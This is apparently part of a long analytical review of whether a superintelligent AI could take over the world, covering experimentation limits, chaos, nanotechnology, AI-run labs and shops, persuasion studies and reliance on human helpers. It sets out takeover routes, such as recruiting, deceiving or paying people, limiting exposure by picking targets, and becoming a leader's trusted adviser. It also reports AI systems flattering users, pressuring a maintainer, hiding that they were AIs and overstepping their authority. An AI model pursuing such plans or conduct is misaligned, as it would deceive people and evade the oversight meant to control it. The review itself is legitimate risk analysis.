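Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates the claim that thinking can replace most experiments. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. With a decade to study each, scientists work out much of the physics of the world in the pictures.

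In this story, humanity plays the part of the AI. The humans conclude that they live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. They trick these beings into giving them internet access, solve the outside world's equivalent of protein folding, and persuade someone there to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the beings outside.

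Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that each new bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But that limit is high, since twenty bits could pick out one possibility in a million, and each picture in his story has four million bits.

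titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, objects that most of those bits would have no bearing on gravity. After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, another frame adds almost nothing. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, who held that masses attract each other, because they move downwards together and not towards each other. If they are half a metre apart, their mutual attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, but he needed massive balls, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. General relativity is harder still to detect, and the early evidence for it came from telescopes. titotal, a computational physicist, illustrated the post with pictures of an apple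 and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

Yudkowsky could answer that he only said the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true. But one hypothesis among many is a poor basis for building anything. titotal accepts that an AI with the results of all historical experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. A real AI would have those results from reading the scientific literature. The practical question is whether existing data also contain the answers to unsolved problems.

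Thinking can sometimes replace new experiments when the necessary data already exist. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. Careful thinkers could therefore accept the theory before the eclipse of 1919 provided a new test. More recently, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequences, much as the humans in Yudkowsky's story did. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and few other problems in biology have such good data. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adds that predictive models train mainly on published successes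 and lack data from failed experiments, so even an AI that had read everything in print would miss much of what laboratories have already tried.

### A week to master DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the strong claim to biology in their 2025 book. Their "best wild guess", quoted in Understanding AI, is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. They think the main difficulty in custom biology is understanding the language of DNA and RNA, more than making the tools. They describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and infer that an AI that understood biochemistry well enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

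A week leaves almost no time for experiments. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that cloning DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. The guess therefore assumes that existing data are nearly sufficient, and McCarty gives reasons to doubt this. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a gene from a cress plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. When scientists deleted the gene for an important protein in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died soon after birth and the others seemed entirely normal. A superintelligence would surely learn more from the existing data than biologists have, but it couldn't learn from measurements that nobody has made.

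Lee argues in Understanding AI that organisms are too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to fully understand or control. At some point an AI would have to test its predictions in the real world, which is slow and error-prone. He thinks the same is true of wars, elections and cultural change.

Lee also finds support in the book's own claim that engineers grow AI instead of crafting it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. They write that if the process that gave peacocks their long tails ran again, the result would be wildly different, and you couldn't predict the details "no matter how clever you are." Living things are also grown, so Lee asks how an AI could design them to order.

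The two claims are in tension, but they don't contradict each other. Predicting what evolution will produce is harder than making an organism that does a chosen job, because a designer can use the parts she understands and avoid the rest. AI companies have also found that growing a system can produce useful results without understanding how it works. An AI could breed organisms in a similar way, making many variants and keeping the best, as biologists already do to improve proteins. But it would need many trials. A computer can run a training step in seconds, while *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to divide even in ideal conditions, and a person or machine must then measure each variant. The comparison with AI training therefore supports Lee's claim that progress would be slow more than his claim that full control is impossible.

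### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some events would remain unpredictable even to an unlimited intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) bases this claim on chaos theory, which studies systems where a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 \, e^{\lambda t}$$

- $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the first measurement.
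- $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error in the forecast after time $t$.
- $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is called the Lyapunov time.

Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. If measurements become a million times more accurate, the error takes longer to grow back to its old size, but only by

$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{13.8}{0.35} \approx 40 \text{ days.}$$

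Another millionfold improvement would add only another 40 days. A superintelligence might design far better instruments and still see only a little further ahead.

Weather is even less predictable than this example suggests. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances grow quickly where warm air rises and moisture condenses, then spread until they affect the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Simulations indicate that this limit on forecasting is a property of the atmosphere, so better measurements can't extend it very far.

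Chaos also affects forecasts of what people will do. AI Impacts reports that chaotic activity among neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Even an extremely accurate simulation of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original wherever such activity mattered, so an AI couldn't rehearse a conversation on the simulation and be sure how the real person would respond. But people have habits, and an AI could still learn what usually persuades them. AI Impacts rules out plans in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long, planned chain of events that ends in human extinction.

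Unpredictability may also reduce the advantage of greater intelligence. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, since detailed predictions fail over longer periods and people have to rely on rules of thumb. They cite the Swedish test scores, in which doctors score higher than chief executives, and conclude that humans with the help of narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts discusses their argument but thinks this conclusion is unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations and many things that people do badly aren't chaotic.

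### Acting without exact predictions

Humans dominate other species despite facing the same chaos. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* therefore argues that the objection from chaos would seem to rule out human achievements too. To exclude a takeover on these grounds, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that. This refutes the claim that chaos makes takeover impossible, but it doesn't show that there is an undiscovered regularity that would let an AI take over.

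An agent can often make a plan that works whatever happens. For example, people can build a roof without being able to forecast next month's weather. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their supplement that an AI could take its ten best guesses about some unknown fact and build a device that works under all of them. They cite the first GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time with or without a correction for Einstein's theory of relativity.

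If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 35 per cent chance of success. An equally good backup for every step raises that to 90 per cent if each backup fails independently of the original. A backup doesn't help if it depends on the same false belief as the original step.

Feedback is another way to manage without exact predictions. A driver corrects the steering when the car drifts, without forecasting every gust of wind. Engineers can also control some chaotic systems. A double pendulum normally swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable, provided the controlling signals arrive faster than the Lyapunov time.

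Pinball illustrates the disagreement. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the width of an atom would exceed a centimetre after about 12 hits. *You can't predict a game of pinball* infers from this that any player's skill has a ceiling. One reader objected that this doesn't follow, because the calculation leaves out the player, who can keep intervening. Good players try to keep the ball where they can control it.

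Lee's examples of wars and elections are similar, since a general can win by reacting faster than the enemy without having predicted the battle. But reacting to feedback requires constant information and some means of acting on it. An AI that relied on feedback couldn't set a plan in motion and wait, and its human opponents would be adjusting their plans too.

Better theories can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their supplement that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour of shopping remains. They expect an AI to shorten that hour too, which stands for the time spent on experiments. It could reanalyse old data to avoid a test, find a quicker test, or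 run many tests at once and untangle the results.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 on thinking and 50 on ten five-day rounds of experiments. Instant thinking would cut the total to 50 days. If better theories also reduced the ten rounds to two, the project would take ten days, and laboratories that worked twice as fast would cut that to five. Faster thinking alone only doubles the pace in this example, and the rest of the gain comes from fewer and shorter experiments.

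The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. They mapped most of the genome in the final two years. The project shows how much a slow process can speed up once people work on its slowest step, but it still took 13 years, and some of the speedup came from better machines that people had to build.

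### Molecular machines

The tiny machines in Yudkowsky's story are still part of his argument. Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, that the book's fictional takeover includes "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". The idea comes largely from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that machines could one day position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

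The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that no mechanical fingers could handle single atoms, because the fingers would also be made of atoms and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already assemble proteins according to instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. Nobody has since built the kind of machine Drexler described or proved it impossible.

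Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that much harder and faster machines are possible, or that anyone could design them correctly at the first attempt. In *That Alien Message*, the first machines build a second generation, which builds a third. A mistake at any stage could stop the process, and a designer who had never tested the chemistry couldn't reliably estimate how likely one was.

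Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes that researchers test such claims by defining a technology precisely, stating how many AI systems there are and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long the work would take.

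Engineering on paper has sometimes succeeded. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead of their time. Epoch AI, which gives these examples, admits that it chose successful ones. Even so, showing that something is possible is different from having it, and engineers spent much of those 41 years building and testing rockets. An AI might shorten that period a great deal, but Tsiolkovsky's calculation gives no reason to think it could skip it.

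A takeover that used persuasion, computer hacking or existing weapons would need no nanotechnology, so the "finds a way" premise could still be true if Smalley was right. But the premise's defenders would lose their most striking example of how an AI without a body could start with a few vials of chemicals and soon build whatever it needed.

### What AI has done in laboratories

Recent projects in which AI directed experiments show which parts of research now take the most time. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks prepared and measured the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six months, six rounds and nearly 30,000 mixtures, the protein cost $422 a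 gram, compared with a previous record of $698.

People contributed a good deal to this result. They prepared and loaded the chemicals, and changed solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped after these changes, so it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the team tested only one protein and that the laboratory work still needed experienced operators.

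The mixtures had to incubate for about 20 hours in each round, and a more intelligent planner could not have shortened that. But over six rounds, incubation took only five days. Most of the six months went on other things, and a larger or better organised laboratory might have saved much of that time. Slow work in today's laboratories therefore does not always reflect a physical limit.

A chemistry project by Google and the company Molecule.one shows that people and AI can both miss a simple fact until someone runs the experiment. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's Maria system took three days to propose a reaction and produce a detailed plan. The reaction would remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that Maria then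 planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, human chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that.

Almost none of the experiments removed the nitrogen atom. Human chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all of them were incompatible. Backup plans can fail together when they share an error, as hundreds of these variations did. One experiment without the pair had worked, however, and the team built on it. The next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and the last in six of seven. A month after starting, the team had a reaction that worked with a wide range of starting materials.

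A superintelligence might have spotted the incompatibility in advance, and the researchers think more computing power would correct some of the AI's weaknesses. But the project succeeded because the team could try something, find out why it failed and try again. The 384 experiments took half an hour to plan and days to run and analyse.

Experiments can be much faster when the chemistry allows it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS, an automated platform described in a 2026 study, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a nanomaterial brighter. It ran the reactions in tiny flowing droplets, measured each product automatically and then adjusted the recipe. Scientists had chosen the ingredients and the goal.

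Living cells are slower, and ideas about them accumulate faster than laboratories can test them. An AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids, and people still did some of the physical work.

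Connecting AI to laboratory equipment takes time too. *LAP* (2026) notes that A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, controls 28 devices through custom software. AI could presumably write much of that software, but some problems are harder to detect from a computer. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had been ruining an experiment.

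*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a laboratory test can confirm a result without testing the AI's explanation of it, so even a successful experiment may not improve the theory behind it. To do fewer experiments later, an AI would need correct explanations, and checking those may take more experiments first.

Mathematics has none of these delays, because a proof needs no incubation or chemicals. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, often within minutes. OpenAI says that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, but that in biology "progress runs through the lab". In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days for some of them. A year later, models from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five within the time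 allowed to human contestants. AI systems have since moved on to research problems.

Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will progress as fast in biology or engineering. It is better evidence about programming and hacking, where an AI can also try something and learn within seconds whether it worked. An AI that wanted power quickly would have good reason to choose a plan that required as little new laboratory science as possible.

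## Acting on the world without a body

Even a plan that needs no new science needs somebody or something to carry it out. A program on a server can't turn a key, load a lorry or hold a gun, and some critics think this rules out a takeover. This embodiment objection has three versions, which differ in strength.

1. Software can't affect the physical world at all.
2. Software can affect the physical world, but only through people and machines that others control.
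3. Software can get people and machines to act for it, but it can't keep itself running without human workers.

The claim about upkeep, which concerns power stations and chip factories, could be true even if the other two were false. Those two are about whether an AI could get anything done at all.

Software can affect the physical world without a body. It steers airliners and controls the dose from hospital drug pumps. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an online essay, describes newcomers to the debate who reason that computers "don't have arms and legs so they can't hurt us." The Stuxnet of the title, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, wasn't intelligent, but it damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the technicians' screens showed false readings.

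But Stuxnet fits the claim about dependence quite well. People wrote it, and the plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet, so somebody probably had to carry it inside. It then worked through machines that Iran had built for another purpose.

### Stephen Hawking and his cat

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk from 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could imagine how the cat would behave and think of ways to persuade it, but if it didn't want to go in, he couldn't make it, however much he knew about cats. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would start in the same position and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants."

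Cegłowski concludes that an AI would have to act through people. The stronger claim, that a mind without a working body can't affect anything, resembles the case where Hawking is alone with the cat. He would be helpless there, but with other people around he could have asked someone to pick it up. He relied on carers, students and machines for nearly everything he did, and he still travelled the world and wrote one of the best-selling science books ever published.

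Hawking's life is therefore a better guide to dependence than his cat is, though it doesn't settle the matter. His helpers wanted to help him, and his aims did them no harm. Nothing in his life shows that he could have made them act against their own interests, or that they would have kept helping if he had tried.

People are also easier to influence than cats, which can't accept wages, follow an argument or believe a false promise. Cegłowski anticipates part of this reply, and suggests that an AI far more intelligent than people might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. That may be true of an alien mind, but language models learn from human writing, and researchers can measure how well they persuade. People can also be influenced by someone who isn't physically present. Cegłowski, who calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person", used to listen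 to conspiracy theorists on the radio as a young man while driving home through the forest, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

He adds that a body might not help an AI much either. Albert Einstein was strong enough to pick up a cat, but he would have had to use force, and intelligence doesn't help in a scuffle. The cat might do well, but the fact that owners get their cats to the vet suggests that it usually loses.

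### What a mind on a server could use

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million AI workers assumed that they could do only what a person can do from a computer. In his Cold Takes essay, he answers the objection that AI has no body by imagining a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

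The comparison shows that an enemy can have influence without being present. It doesn't show how likely the enemy is to win, because the people on the other planet would also have to find someone on Earth to act for them. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking. The AI could also do any job that a remote worker can do, and it could take control of robots. Karnofsky's list is much the same. Each kind of influence needs something that an AI might not have at the start.

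| Kind of influence | What the AI needs first |
|---|---|
| Paying people | Money, and people or banks willing to deal with it |
| Persuading people | A way to reach them, and often repeated contact |
| Deceiving people | A lie that survives whatever checks they make |
| Threatening people | Something they fear, and a reason to think the AI could do it |
| Using connected machines | Access that the owners have granted or failed to close off |

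Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But most of those bosses had built a gang before their arrest, and people obeyed them because they already had gunmen, money and a reputation for using both. A new AI would have to build all of that without a body. Even a boss who runs his gang well from prison usually stays there, since controlling a gang is much easier than controlling a state.

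The supplement gives a more recent example of an AI with supporters. When OpenAI withdrew a model called GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model had habitually flattered its users, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smarter AI could do if it were trying to build a following. OpenAI restored the model to paying users within days but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite more protests, so the users' loyalty delayed the withdrawal without preventing it.

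They also mention a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. This shows that people will act on false information from a machine, at least when they stand to lose only an evening. This is far from directing a crowd, since the people just waited for a while and went home.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could also make honest offers to potential allies, telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Such an offer would appeal only to people who believe that the AIs will win and that they will keep their word once nobody can force them to. The earliest recruits, whom an AI would need most, would have the least reason to believe either.

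According to both replies, people will hand AI a good deal of control without being tricked. Karnofsky thinks companies will put AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly including robots and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to put their systems in charge of fleets of robots "while congratulating themselves on their boldness." If they are right, the claim that an AI can act only through machines that others control is true now but will become less true each year.

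### How well AI persuades

The largest test of AI persuasion so far comes from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

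| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on ratings (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

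The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still kept its lead, and no individual human was clearly more persuasive than the AI was on average.

The AI won mainly because it wrote so much so quickly. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

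This is good evidence that AI can persuade strangers, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence makes an AI much more persuasive. These models didn't seem to win by understanding people better than a champion debater does. A superintelligence might understand people better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more persuasive that would make it. An AI would also lose most of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation, because nobody can follow 294 words a second.

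The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each person give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Helping an AI take power would require far more of a person than giving pennies to a well-known charity, and we don't know whether the AI would still be more persuasive than the canvassers when the stakes were higher.

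Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting helpers would therefore have to keep talking to them.

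Reaching a large audience might not be difficult for an AI that people already talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system's reach is still limited, because digital platforms check who is using them and people have limited attention. They also observe that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A popular chatbot would already have an audience, although its developer might be able to read its messages.

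### Working for an AI

Paying people is simpler than changing their minds, and AI systems have already done it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It could also pay Andon Labs an hourly rate to send someone to refill the fridge.

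The model had little trouble working without a body, but its poor judgement caused serious problems, and the shop lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and gave discounts to people who talked it into them. It once said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Newer models did better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that better tools and stricter procedures nearly eliminated weeks with a loss, and that the business expanded to New York and London. People still stocked the shelves and approved purchases. An AI that relies on conversation to get things done can also be manipulated through it, and people found the model easy to fool. One employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. When someone reported thefts, it offered a staff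 member a security guard job that it had no authority to offer, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. In a similar test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on a Claude model. According to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life, which cites Bloomberg, Luna found decorators through Yelp, a website that lists local businesses, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna couldn't unlock the door, stack shelves or stop a thief. So it interviewed applicants and hired two people at $22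 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. By August, Luna had also fired a worker for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written.

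An AI can find people to do ordinary physical work and direct them well enough to open a shop. Some services now exist for this purpose, such as RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026 that lets AI agents book people for errands and other physical tasks.

But in the terms of *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, Luna had keyholder power only because Andon Labs had lent it some. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also signed the lease, obtained the permits and supplied the money, and it could cancel the credit card at any time. The staff took normal jobs with a real company behind them, so their decision is little evidence of who would work for an AI that was hiding from its owners.

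An AI without a sponsor would also have to earn the money to pay its helpers. Luna had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report, and its mistakes with the rota once closed the shop for several days. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor in September found no customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a much better start for a café in Stockholm that another of the company's agents ran. Neither business is a good test of what a superintelligence could earn, because anybody would find it hard to make money from a shop selling scented candles, and an AI could sell computer code without a shop.

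### When the helpers are beginners

Some plans would need helpers more skilled than a shop assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might manage without robots if it had "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", as their supplement puts it. That depends on how well an AI could use its knowledge to get competent work from other people.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models of the time. The researchers switched off the filters that normally stop these models from answering dangerous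 questions about biology.

| Result | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with language models completed the core tasks, and five people without them did. The researchers had chosen the number of participants by assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It therefore shows that the models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they helped a useful amount.

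Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with language models were more likely to reach the step than people without them. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that they made success less likely, to 2.62.

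The models often recommended the wrong materials or gave incorrect DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that workers don't write down, and it is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading instructions. Experts had expected tacit knowledge to make growing cells hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the people who had only the internet managed it.

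A superintelligence would presumably give better advice. It might also watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, whereas 40 per cent of the trial participants with language models never uploaded a picture. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks.

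An AI could avoid the problem by recruiting experts instead. GPT-5's protein project, for example, relied on experienced operators. But experts are more likely than beginners to recognise a dangerous project and to know whom to call about it, so people who can do the work tend to be harder to deceive about it.

### Refusal, error and exposure

Critics of the takeover argument stress that a human helper can say no, make a mistake, tell a friend or leave a trail that investigators can follow. In a small example from a UK test report of August 2026, an AI agent pressured the real maintainer of a piece of software, who refused.

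One refusal doesn't matter much if the AI can ask somebody else, but every request also alerts someone who might report it. Suppose an AI approaches a million people with a proposal that 1 in 10,000 will accept, and 1 in 1,000 of the others report it. The AI gains 100 helpers and sets off about 1,000 reports. If it could pick out the 10,000 most promising people and 1 in 100 of them agreed, it would still gain 100 helpers but set off only about ten reports. Better judgement of people would therefore greatly reduce the AI's risk of exposure, which is one way intelligence could make up for the lack of a body. Some risk would remain, since even one report could expose the AI if someone took it seriously.

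Keeping helpers quiet gets harder as their number grows. If each of 20 helpers has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is about 36 per cent. For 100 helpers it is less than 1 per cent. Payments, phone calls and messages also leave records, and if the AI runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have a copy of everything it has written.

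People can't reveal a plan they don't know about, however. Most of the hundred thousand workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, which is strong evidence that a large organisation can use thousands of people for a purpose they don't understand. But the American government paid the workers, housed them and censored their letters, and Soviet spies still obtained the design.

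Winning over an institution's leaders also might not give an AI control of the institution. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's vice-president, defence minister and head of the KGB tried to seize power. They had formal authority over the army and the secret police, but elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Institutions can be quite easy to rob. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Deceiving one person got the fraudsters the money but not control of the company, which called the police. An AI could do a lot of damage this way, but a takeover requires control that people can't reverse, and fraud tends to last only until somebody checks.

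The more promising route for an AI would be to become the trusted adviser of people who already command institutions. It wouldn't need to win over each soldier or clerk, because they would be following their usual leaders. The coup shows that even this can fail when the orders are shocking enough. Orders that each looked reasonable would meet much less resistance, and the leaders might not realize they were giving anything up.

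A critic commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that people can block any AI takeover plan at its last step by keeping control of the weapons and robot factories it would need. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to keep important tools from an AI, this works only if the AI can't persuade or trick people into giving it access.

An AI that can act only through people and machines that others control is therefore in a weak position only as long as those others can notice what it is doing and refuse it. This dependence makes a quick takeover by a single AI with no money, allies or access much less likely than the "finds a way" premise suggests. It offers less protection against an AI that people have already put in charge of their companies, robots and weapons. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a podcast, "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization,"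 Observer reports. His company does this partly to find out where AI fails, and it watches closely, but a business that automated only to save money might not watch closely.

Even then, an AI would need people to turn up for work. Luna's shop closed when the staff rota went wrong, and the power stations and chip factories that Luna depends on also need workers.

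## Could AI survive without people?

An AI might be able to hire, persuade and command people but still need them to keep running. People generate the electricity its chips use and repair its machines when they break down. AI Impacts writes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for such a system. It would soon stop working if it killed everyone or turned everyone against it.

This is the strongest version of the embodiment objection because it applies even if no one notices the AI's plot or refuses an order.

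### From the mine to the data centre

A chip starts as quartz. Miners dig it up, and refiners turn it into silicon and remove nearly every impurity. Other factories melt the silicon, draw it into a large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. A chip factory, or fab, then builds billions of tiny switches on each wafer by repeating a few operations hundreds of times. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, etches part of the surface away and adds new material. Workers elsewhere package the finished chips and mount them in servers, which need a building, cooling and steady power.

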